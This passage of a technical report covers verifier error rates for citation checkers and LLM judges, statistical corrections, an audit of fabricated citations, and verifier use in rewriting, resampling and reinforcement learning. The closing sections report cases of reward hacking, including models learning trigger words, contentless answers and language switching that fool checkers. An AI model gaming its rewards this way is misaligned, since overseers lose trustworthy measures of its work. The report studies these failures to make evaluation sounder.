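| After any change of model, prompt, matching rules or source | The full test set, on the old and new versions on the same day | A result outside limits set beforehand |

The daily test should use the same 300 references each time, so that any change comes from the verifier or its sources. They must also bypass the cache, or the program will reuse old lookups. Running them several times in the first week shows how many verdicts normally vary. If the verifier then changed as much as Sonnet did, about 75 of the 300 verdicts would differ, but the number of false alarms would rise by only about seven. At the earlier estimate of $13.25 per 1,000 references for Sonnet with tools, this test costs about $4 a day.

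The routine includes fresh references each month because fixed ones can't show how the verifier handles new papers. The fixed references help explain an alert from ordinary use. If flags double and the fixed references also get different verdicts than before, the verifier or one of its sources has probably changed. If their verdicts stay the same, the incoming references are more likely to be the cause, either because more of them are wrong or because more of them are recent.

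The alert for failed lookups needs a realistic baseline. In one comparison by Kim and colleagues, 53.7% of references had at least one lookup that never finished. With working access keys and a slower request rate, the share fell to 10.0%. Failed lookups also change verdicts. In a test with 119 references, the verifier cleared 24% of flags when arXiv responded normally, but only 12% when most requests to it failed.

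A weekly HALLMARK job reruns the DOI lookup on the whole main set and another tool on 50 references. For tools with tight rate limits, the job only verifies a checksum, a short code that shows whether a stored results file has changed. This check protects the published figures, but it can't detect whether a service now gives different answers.

Besides the details already stored with each verdict, a daily run should record the model version that the provider reports, the exact prompt and the release date of any downloaded database. When an alert goes off, the operator can compare these records with those from the last normal run. Until someone finds the cause, the operator should hold flags for review and label passes "not verified". The operator should also recheck every verdict issued since the last normal run. With daily tests, that is at most one day's verdicts, whereas nobody can say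 on which day between May and September the two Claude models changed.

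## Correcting a reliability figure for the verifier's errors

If a developer publishes the share of outputs that a verifier flags as a model's error rate, the figure mixes the generator's mistakes with the verifier's. The formula given earlier for the apparent error rate, here called q, shows how the true error rate π, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f combine:

q = πd + (1 − π)f = f + π(d − f)

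The second form shows that the apparent error rate is f for a generator that never errs and only d for one that always errs. For a verifier with d = 0.80 and f = 0.05, as in the first worked example, a fall in the true rate from 20% to 10% looks like a fall from 20% to 12.5%. This verifier's false alarms and missed errors cancel out when the true rate is 20%. The apparent rate is too high when the true rate is lower than that, and too low when it is higher.

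### Solving for the true rate

Anyone who knows d and f can subtract f from both sides and divide by d − f:

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the first worked example, the verifier flagged 27.5% of outputs, and (0.275 − 0.05) / 0.75 gives the true error rate of 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same correction for results judged by a language model. Its formula looks different because it estimates accuracy instead of the error rate, and the two estimates add up to 100%.

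The formula gives a negative error rate if q is below f, and one above 100% if q is above d. Either can happen by chance, especially when errors are rare, or because d and f were measured on a different kind of output. If d equals f, the formula gives no answer.

The denominator is Youden's index, J, and when it is close to zero, small changes in q produce large changes in the estimate. HalRef, one of the five citation checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested, flagged 77 of 104 references and had a J of about −0.02. Correcting that count necessarily gives the true error rate of 32%, because HalRef's rates were measured on the same references. But if HalRef flagged 78 of another 104 references, the estimate would be −18%, and with 76 flags it would be 82%.

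When errors are rare, the corrected error rate is imprecise even with a good verifier. Suppose d is 0.90 and f is 0.05, each measured on 150 labelled references, and the verifier flags 6% of 10,000 new ones. The corrected error rate is 1.2%, but its 95% interval runs from about −3% to 5%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of f, so running the verifier on a million more references would barely narrow the interval. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 3,500 correct references with human labels. Lee and colleagues also propose a way to divide the labelling between correct and wrong references that shortens the interval. In this example, labelling 290 correct references and 10 wrong ones, instead of 150 of each, would cut the margin from about four points to three.

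Some researchers replace negative corrected estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviewers are similar. Its classifier correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so an apparent rate below 3.2% becomes zero after correction. This avoids a negative percentage, but a reader may take the zero as evidence that there are no similar pairs. Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases averages. If the true rate is zero in ten groups, roughly half the estimates will be negative, and setting those to zero makes the average positive. It is safer to report the uncorrected estimate and its interval as well.

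### An improvement that did not happen

The correction works only if d and f hold for the outputs whose error rate is being reported. For example, Kim and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ChatGPT references that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand. Working from memory, Claude flagged 94% of the wrong references written by GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those written by GPT-4. The published totals fit 94 of 100 and 40 of 69, with abstentions counted as misses. The false alarm rate for the two generators combined was 5.8%.

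To isolate the verifier's effect, we now assume that both generators get 20% of their references wrong. The real rates were different.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed true error rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Apparent error rate | 23.4% | 16.2% |
| Corrected with each generator's own detection rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Corrected with GPT-3.5's detection rate | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Corrected with the combined detection rate (79%) | 24.0% | 14.2% |

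GPT-4's apparent error rate is seven percentage points lower than GPT-3.5's, although the two models are equally unreliable. Correcting GPT-4's figure with GPT-3.5's detection rate widens this false gap to eight points, and using the combined rate for both models widens it to ten. GPT-4 could get 34% of its references wrong and have the same apparent error rate as GPT-3.5 would if it got 20% wrong.

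Sonnet did worse on GPT-4's references because their errors were subtler. Across both generators, it caught 96% of the invented articles on which it gave a verdict, but only 18% of the real articles listed with the wrong authors. GPT-4 invented fewer articles, so a larger share of its errors were of the kind that Sonnet usually missed. A better generator can therefore lower the apparent error rate both by making fewer errors and by making errors that the verifier is more likely to miss.

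Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, so the improvement was real. If those were the true error rates here, the apparent rates from Sonnet would be 54% and 15%, which exaggerates the improvement only slightly. The distortion matters most when two models have similar error rates, as successive versions of one model often do.

False alarm rates can also vary between models. Kim and colleagues' own tool, bibtex-updater, wrongly flagged 5.3% of GPT-3.5's correct references and 7.8% of GPT-4's. The samples are too small to show that the difference is real. If it is real and errors are rare, it would by itself make GPT-4 look about 2.5 percentage points worse than GPT-3.5.

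The safe course is to measure d and f on a labelled sample of each generator's own outputs, from the same prompts and period as the reported figure. Lee and colleagues showed that rates measured on other outputs are valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Sonnet's verdicts also depended on the kind of error in a reference, so its rates measured on GPT-3.5's references didn't apply to GPT-4's.

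### Combining human labels with automatic verdicts

If people have to label a sample of the generator's outputs anyway, they can estimate the error rate directly from that sample. The automatic verdicts can then make the estimate more precise. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. A later version, PPI++, uses this formula:

estimated error rate = error rate in the labelled sample + λ × (apparent rate in all outputs − apparent rate in the labelled sample)

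Suppose Sonnet flags 16.2% of 10,000 references written by GPT-4. People check a random 500 and find that 104 are wrong, or 20.8%. Sonnet had flagged 85 of those 500, or 17.0%. The sample has a slightly higher share of flagged references than the full set, so it probably has a slightly higher share of errors too, and the formula lowers the estimate to allow for this. The weight λ depends on how closely Sonnet's verdicts follow the human labels. Here it should be about 0.6, which gives 20.8% + 0.6 × (16.2% − 17.0%) = 20.3%.

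How much the automatic verdicts help depends on the verifier. With 500 human labels alone, the margin of error at a true rate of 20% is about 3.5 points. Adding Sonnet's verdicts reduces it to 2.9 points, the same as using 720 human labels. With the higher detection rate Sonnet had on GPT-3.5's references, the margin would be 2.0 points, equivalent to almost 1,500 human labels.

The benefit is much smaller when errors are rare. If 2% of references were wrong and the verifier had Claude Opus 4.7's error rates on HALLMARK, 500 labels would give only about the precision of 540 labels used without the verifier. It would then be more efficient to sample flagged and passed references separately, estimate the share of errors in each group, and weight the two shares by group size.

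The basic formula needs human labels for a random sample of all the outputs, not just the flagged ones. It also assumes the human labels are correct, so labellers' mistakes remain in the estimate.

### Comparing two models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared these methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions in mathematics and biology, and a language model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

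| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was more accurate in biology, but Qwen scored much higher on the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting both models with the same rates made the error far worse, because the correction divides the false difference by J. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate correctly placed Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval excluded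 the true value.

PPI++ works better with a weak judge because λ shrinks towards zero as the verdicts become less informative, so the result approaches the estimate from the human labels alone. In simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), PPI++ was also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, particularly with weak judges. However, PPI++ needs human labels for every generator. Fiedler shows that reusing labels collected for another model and setting λ to remove the bias turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen, with the same instability.

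Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference, as in biology, is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing rates is safe. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction produced a confident false result.

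J also stays the same when d and f rise or fall by the same amount. A verifier with d = 0.90 and f = 0.10 on one generator, and d = 0.95 and f = 0.15 on another, has a J of 0.80 on both. Correcting the second generator's figure with the first one's rates would make the estimated error rate 6.25 percentage points too high.

### What an interval should include

An interval that reflects only the number of outputs can be far too narrow. In the GPT-4 example, with 10,000 outputs, treating Sonnet's rates as exact gives a corrected error rate of 20% plus or minus 1.4 points. But Sonnet's detection rate was estimated from 69 wrong references and its false alarm rate from about 170 correct ones. Including the uncertainty in these estimates widens the margin to about seven points.

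Bootstrapping accounts for both sources of uncertainty together. The analyst repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the estimate each time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, each of 10,000 rounds draws a new set of 82 papers and generates new values for the classifier's two error rates. Drawing whole papers matters because pairs from one paper may resemble each other. For a citation verifier, the equivalent is to draw whole bibliographies. If two generators answered the same prompts, each draw should keep the two answers to a prompt together.

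A hosted model's verdicts may also vary between runs, so the interval should include variation across repeated runs, or the report should note that it doesn't. Fiedler asks for the name of the correction, the size of the labelled sample, whether models shared that sample, and the judge's two error rates with an interval for each. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the corrected figure improves on the raw one.

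A bootstrap cannot account for the error from using a detection rate measured on different outputs. In biology, the shared correction gave an interval entirely below zero, although the true difference was positive. Sampling more of the same data would have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

### Abstentions in reported figures

Abstentions affect the correction as well as the verifier's own scores. Technical failures left DeepSeek-R1 without a verdict on 180 of 831 HALLMARK references, as described earlier. The rates that Kim and colleagues published imply these counts:

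| | Wrong references | Correct references |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 334 | 76 |
| Passed | 79 | 162 |
| Undecided | 106 | 74 |
| Total | 519 | 312 |

These counts give the two detection rates mentioned earlier: 334 out of 413 (0.809) if the undecided references are excluded, and 334 out of 519 (0.644) if they count as passes. The second rate applies to anyone who lets undecided references through.

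The apparent error rate varies just as much. It is 49% if undecided references count as passes, 63% if they are dropped, and 71% if they count as flags. The true rate is 62%, so dropping them works here, but only because the verifier left similar shares of wrong and correct references undecided and its errors on the rest nearly cancelled out.

The correction goes badly wrong if q counts abstentions differently from d and f. For example, dividing DeepSeek-R1's flags by all 831 references, then correcting the result with rates that exclude abstentions, gives an error rate of 36%. This is an easy mistake to make with published scores. In HALLMARK's main table, the language models' rates exclude abstentions, while bibtex-updater's rates count them as passes. Excluding them would raise bibtex-updater's detection rate from 82.0% to 99.2% without changing any verdicts.

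Leaving out abstentions makes a generator look more reliable than it is if the verifier is more likely to abstain on wrong outputs than on correct ones. Sonnet abstained on 15 of the ChatGPT references, and the published rates imply that 14 of those were wrong.

Readers can detect these problems if a report gives the numbers of references flagged, passed and undecided. The decided share alone may be unreliable. Kim and colleagues found that 14 of their 42 results files recorded both a decided share of 100% and at least one undecided reference.

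### An audit of 2.5 million papers

Some audits measure only part of what a correction needs. Maxim Topaz and colleagues published one such audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The letter describes a search of 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, according to the text reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, and the team excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay (2026).

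The program compared references with database records, then applied a series of filters to remove false alarms. One step used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences, such as informally shortened titles. The program labelled 4,046 references as likely fabrications (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*). They appeared in nearly 3,000 papers (Columbia Nursing, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*).

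A masked check of 500 entries put the flag precision at 91%, so about 3,680 of the flagged references were fabricated. That implies about four false alarms per million correct references, far fewer than any verifier in HALLMARK. But the team notes that the check "estimates precision but not recall" (the detection rate). The filters that removed false alarms may also have removed real fabrications. If each of four filters wrongly cleared a tenth of the fabrications that reached it, only 66% would remain.

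The total number of fabrications is the number correctly flagged plus the number among the passes. Because the program passed about 97 million references, even a tiny share of errors among them would change the total:

| Fabricated references among the passes | Missed | Total fabricated | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97 | about 3,800 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 970 | about 4,700 | 79% |
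| 1 in 10,000 | 9,700 | about 13,400 | 27% |

The audit can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it gives a lower limit on the number of fabrications but no upper limit. Kim and colleagues describe the reported rate as bounded above but not below, which seems to be the wrong way round. Checking a random sample of the passes would take a lot of work, since ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean checking about 30,000 references and finding no fabrications. It would take less work to plant invented references and count how many the program catches, and to check by hand a sample of the references that the filters cleared.

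The audit left out 28.5 million references, which adds to the uncertainty. An invented article has no PubMed record, so a reference to it can carry only another paper's identifier or an invalid one. Many fabrications probably have no identifier and are therefore among the excluded references. Of the references that the program checked, about 38 per million were confirmed fabrications. If the rate were ten times as high among the excluded references, they would include almost 11,000 fabrications. Practical Neurology lists this exclusion among the team's stated limitations, along with the restriction to open-access papers.

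The evidence that fabricated references increased is much stronger than the evidence for their total number. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, roughly a tenfold rise. News reports also mention a 12-fold rise, which must use a different measure or period. If the program detected the same share of fabrications each year, the size of the rise would be correct even if the program missed most of them. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if the detection rate had increased tenfold, for example from 9% to 90%, which is hard to believe for one program applied to all the papers.

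Smaller changes in the detection rate could still make the real rise much larger or smaller. If newer models' fabrications were subtler and detection fell from 94% to 58%, as Sonnet's did between GPT-3.5's fabrications and GPT-4's, the real rise would be about 17-fold. If detection rose from 60% to 90%, perhaps because more fabrications carried a mismatched identifier, the real rise would be about sevenfold.

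False alarms could also distort the trend, because the flag precision of 91% is for the whole period and may not hold in each year. If false alarms occurred at a constant rate of about one per 6,800 papers, they would account for about two-fifths of the affected papers in 2023 but only 4% in early 2026. Subtracting them would again turn the tenfold rise into a 17-fold one.

Comparisons between publishers have the same problem. Topaz told Retraction Watch that raw publisher rates would be misleading without adjusting for the number and type of papers each publisher has in PubMed. Detection may also differ between publishers, for instance if some attach PubMed identifiers to more of their references. Planting the same invented references in papers from each year and each large publisher would show how much of any difference in reported rates comes from the program.

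## When verdicts are used to rewrite, select or train outputs

If a verifier only labels outputs, a false alarm wastes some of a reader's time and a missed error leaves the text no worse than before. Many systems now automatically rewrite whatever the verifier flags, generate new answers until one passes, or train the generator to produce outputs that pass. In these systems, the verifier's mistakes change the outputs. Once a system has removed everything its verifier flags, that verifier also can't measure how many errors remain.

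### Rewriting what the verifier flags

Biologists often finish an experiment with a list of genes that respond together, and want to know what process the genes share. A language model can suggest a name for that process and an explanation, but either may be wrong. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4 checks its answers against 18 biomedical databases and revises them.

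GPT-4 first names the process and writes a few paragraphs about the genes. GeneAgent turns the name into claims, for example that six listed genes take part in a particular kind of cell signalling. It extracts the gene symbols and sends them to one or more of four web interfaces. Two, g:Profiler and Enrichr, find known processes whose genes are unusually common in a list. The third retrieves gene records and PubMed articles, and the fourth, which the team built, covers diseases, protein interactions and similar links. GPT-4 compares each claim with the results and labels it supported, partly supported or refuted. GeneAgent then revises the name and paragraphs, checks the paragraphs the same way, rechecks the name and writes the final answer.

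In a test on 1,106 gene sets, GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims and could look up all but 0.4% of them. It judged 84% supported, 1% partly supported and 8% refuted, and gave no clear decision on the other 7%. Wang and colleagues count everything except the 84% as unsupported, so almost half of the "unsupported" claims are ones GeneAgent did not clearly decide. GeneAgent revised its answer for 703 of the 794 gene sets with unsupported claims.

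That is nearly two-thirds of all the gene sets, but the names improved only slightly on average. For the 1,000 sets from Gene Ontology, a curated catalogue of gene functions, the average similarity to the correct name (1 means identical) was 0.705, compared with 0.689 for GPT-4 without the checks. The gain was clearer among the best answers, with 170 names across all the sets having a similarity above 0.9, up from 104.

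Reviewers examined GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims from ten gene sets and judged 122 of them (92%) correct. They judged each verdict against the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so the review tested whether GeneAgent read the records properly, but not whether it had searched the right database. Suppose GeneAgent correctly claims that some genes help to form limbs, then searches a database that covers only diseases, finds nothing about limbs and refutes the claim. A reviewer who saw only the disease records would mark that verdict correct.

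Wang and colleagues report two failures of this sort. GeneAgent sometimes rejected an accurate process name because its databases didn't cover it, and sometimes endorsed a wrong name because it had consulted an unsuitable database. Both kinds of wrong verdict could still agree fully with the retrieved records. If GeneAgent chose a suitable database for 90% of claims and could be right only about those, 92% agreement with the evidence would mean about 83% of its verdicts were correct. To measure the whole verifier, reviewers would have to research each claim themselves, without seeing what GeneAgent had found. They would also need a more typical sample, since GeneAgent refuted 21% of the 132 claims but only 8% of all claims.

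Some of the gene sets came from databases that GeneAgent could query, so a lookup might have returned the expected name. To prevent this, the researchers switched off g:Profiler, which searches Gene Ontology, when testing the Gene Ontology sets. For the sets from MSigDB, another gene-set database, they removed the matching collection from Enrichr. This made the comparison with GPT-4 fairer, but GeneAgent had fewer sources in the test than it would in normal use.

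### When a correction does harm

Whether rewriting helps depends on what happens to both kinds of flagged text. Let r be the share of correctly flagged errors that the rewrite repairs, and h the share of false alarms in which it turns a correct statement into a wrong one. With π, d and f as before:

error rate after rewriting = π − πdr + (1 − π)fh

The verifier in the first worked example has d = 0.80 and f = 0.05. If r is 0.9 and h is 0.5, automatic rewriting reduces an initial error rate of 30% to about 10%. But it raises an initial error rate of 2% to about 3%, because the verifier then flags about three times as many correct statements as wrong ones. Below an initial error rate of about 3.4%, rewriting adds more errors than it removes, so it is riskiest for text that is already accurate.

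In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) measured both r and h. Their system has GPT-4o answer medical questions using a fixed collection of treatment guidelines. It splits each answer into atomic facts, usually about seven, and retrieves the seven most relevant passages for each. GPT-4o labels each fact true or false, rewrites it if false, and checks it again, for up to three rounds. It then rewrites the whole answer to include the corrections. Patient details in the question also count as evidence, so the system doesn't flag a patient's age just because no guideline mentions it.

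Medical experts checked the verdicts and compared the answers before and after:

| Questions | Number | Detection rate | Flag precision | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, also used for tuning | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real hospital cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

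GPT-4o repaired between 92% and 100% of the facts it had correctly flagged. Of the correct facts it had wrongly flagged, it spoiled none in three of the sets and 17% in the hospital cases. These values of r and h are much better than those in the example above. But the same pipeline with Llama 3 70B, an open model, spoiled half of the correct facts it flagged. All these values of h are based on only a handful of false alarms.

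Good corrections to individual facts didn't guarantee a better answer. On the tuning questions, GPT-4o repaired every error it caught and made no correct fact wrong, yet 8% of the answers got worse. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, had the same record on individual facts, but made 10% of its answers worse and improved only 4%. The models probably did the damage when they merged the corrections into the full answer. A rewriting system therefore needs a test of its final text as well as its verdicts.

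The hospital cases showed the largest benefit, which is plausible because those questions were the hardest and left the most room for improvement. However, one member of the team rated those answers, whereas four physicians independently rated the set of 60 questions. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract is for MedGemma 27B, another medical model, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50%, 38%, 25% and 0% of hallucinations in the four sets. These figures are imprecise, since 38% is consistent with detecting three of about eight hallucinations. The whole procedure uses roughly ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

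Repeated rounds also give a wrong fact more chances to pass the verifier. If all three rewrites of a fact are wrong, and the verifier independently catches each one 80% of the time, there is a 49% chance that the verifier will pass at least one of them. The loop then stops and treats the fact as corrected.

### Trying again until something passes

The same problem is much worse when a program keeps generating new answers until one passes. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 99% of the time, and the verifier again has a detection rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. On each try, the chance of a correct answer that passes is 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95%. The chance of a wrong answer that passes is 0.99 × 0.20, or 19.8%. Something passes on about one try in five, and 95% of what passes is wrong:

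| Maximum number of tries | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 19.8% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 47.9% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 86.1% | 9.8% |
| No limit | 4.6% | 95.4% | 0% |

A hundred tries would have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer, but the program would almost certainly accept a wrong one first. If the question has no correct answer, as when someone asks for a paper that was never written, every accepted answer will be wrong.

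In practice, a program handles a mixture of easy and hard questions. Imagine 100 questions, of which 90 are easy enough for each answer to have a 90% chance of being right, while for the other 10 the chance is 1%:

| | One try per question | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 81 | 100 |
| Correct | 77 | 88 |
| Wrong | 4 | 12 |

Retrying adds about 11 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Of the answers accepted on the first try, 5% are wrong, compared with 41% of those accepted on later tries, because most questions that need many tries are hard. The system should therefore record how many tries each answer took and stop after a few.

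In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) questioned some researchers' hope that weak models could match strong ones simply by trying often enough. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with its standard tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that passed. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program cut off their decimals. The program passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

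The passing programs of weaker models were more often wrong. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing attempts, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy, however much computing power is spent on more attempts. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

The researchers also calculated the best limit on tries when a wrong program does harm. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was greater, it could be better not to use the model at all. The best limit varied between models, and some could usefully make many more tries when wrong programs did little harm.

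### Choosing how much to retry

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, confirms the ceiling but shows that retrying can still be useful if someone measures the verifier first. If a is the chance that a try is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of submitting a correct answer after up to N tries is:

(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The bracket approaches 1 as N grows, so a/s is the upper limit. In the example with the difficult question, this limit is 0.0095 / 0.2075, or 4.6%. The formula assumes that tries at the same question are independent, and near-identical answers would violate that assumption.

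Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates these quantities from a small labelled sample, then chooses which models to use, how many tries to allow and how strictly to verify. On new tasks, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

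How strict a verifier should be depends on how many attempts it has to choose from. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI agents can fix real software bugs, a single attempt at each problem solved 32.5% of them. Submitting only attempts that the verifier scored at 0.5 or more reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to submit instead. SPLIT chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

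Asking more judges doesn't always help either. On MATH-500, using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, so the final accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts rejected more wrong answers and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A small labelled sample can show whether more verdicts help.

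Iyengar also found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the standard HumanEval tests, compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. These are shares of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model can do worse on the first measure and better on the second because it writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, if a strong model got 100 of 1,000 programs wrong, a weak one got 900 wrong, and all correct programs passed, then at Iyengar's rates about 31 of the strong model's 931 passing programs would be wrong (3%), compared with about 14 of the weak model's 114 (12%).

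This is another reason to measure a verifier's rates separately for each generator. The operator can also adjust the threshold for each generator, but only if the verifier gives scores rather than just a pass or fail. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so.

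Some programs submit the answer with the highest score instead of the first to pass. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy depends more on whether the very highest scores go to correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that measurements with only a few candidates can't predict performance with many. A verifier that seems good at an ordinary threshold could still choose badly among a thousand answers.

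### How often training rewards go wrong

Unlike selection, training changes the generator, making it more likely to produce whatever passes the check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, described earlier, often scores several answers to the same question as 1 or 0 and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Verifiers used in this way can be far from perfect, according to the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed:

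| Verifier and material | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rules, mathematics | 7% to 14% | Few (at least 99% of accepted answers were correct) |
| Matching rules, general science | 42% to 65% | — |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model, with artificially altered wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Standard tests, short programs | — | 15.3%, though about half of these may be correct |

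Matching rules usually err by rejecting good answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Tests and language-model judges more often err by accepting bad answers. The scoring model in the table is an exception, so a verifier's type is only a rough guide to its errors.

### When training tolerates errors

Random errors weaken the training signal but don't necessarily change its direction. A correct answer gets the reward with probability 1 − f, and a wrong one with probability 1 − d. The difference between these probabilities is d − f, or J. With the rates from the first worked example, a correct answer's average advantage over a wrong one is 0.75 instead of 1, so learning should be slower. If J is zero, correct and wrong answers get the same reward on average, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

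Some models can learn from very noisy rewards. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. It didn't learn when 50% were reversed, which makes J zero. But Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4.

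How the errors are spread also matters. In another study, reversing the rewards for every answer in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing them for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The type of error matters too. At the same J of 0.3, a model trained with a verifier that made more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections scored 14.6, compared with 16.0 when wrong rejections were more common and 20.8 when the rewards were correct.

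### When the model learns the verifier's mistakes

Wrong acceptances harm training much more when the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The model trained with this checker got 0.6% of the problems right on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. A model learns to exploit such a weakness only if it finds the weakness by chance and gets more reward from it than from trying to solve the problem.

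This also happens with mistakes that nobody planted. Some language-model judges accept answers with no real content, and models trained on their verdicts have learned to produce such answers. A low error rate measured before training gives limited protection, because training can make a rare kind of output common.

A model can also learn to avoid wrong rejections. One model began to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected answers in English. Other systematic errors do less damage because the model can't learn to cause them. If the answer key contains mistakes that the model tends to make, accuracy falls gradually as their number grows. In one study, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

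Citation checks could easily create the wrong incentive. A model rewarded whenever a cited paper exists could earn the full reward by citing the same few famous papers everywhere, whether or not they support the text. The verifier's detection rate for invented papers would then be irrelevant, since the model would no longer invent any. Checking whether each paper supports the text would help, but the model could then learn which unsupported claims that check tends to pass.

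A verifier's error rates can also change during development. In a test outside training, one verifier without an answer key caught 68% of a weak generator's errors but only 17% of a strong one's. If the same happens as a model improves during training, a single measurement at the start will greatly overstate the share of errors the verifier catches by the end.

### Remedies for noisy rewards

No remedy in the survey works against every kind of error. These have some evidence behind them:

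| Remedy | Measured effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks answers that the rules reject | 2.6 to 2.8 points more accuracy, for 6% more time per training step | It may also accept wrong answers |
| Adjust the training calculation for known error rates | 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study with real verifiers, up to 6.7 in another | Fails if the answer key repeats the model's own mistakes |
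| Repair weak software tests | Fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrong acceptances | Helps only where someone has looked |
| Retrain a judge on inputs that fooled it | Prevented all eight collapses seen without it | A new search still found inputs that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time |
| Use a trusted checker for some training steps | Prevented collapse when used on every second step | Expensive, and the model kept producing the trick |

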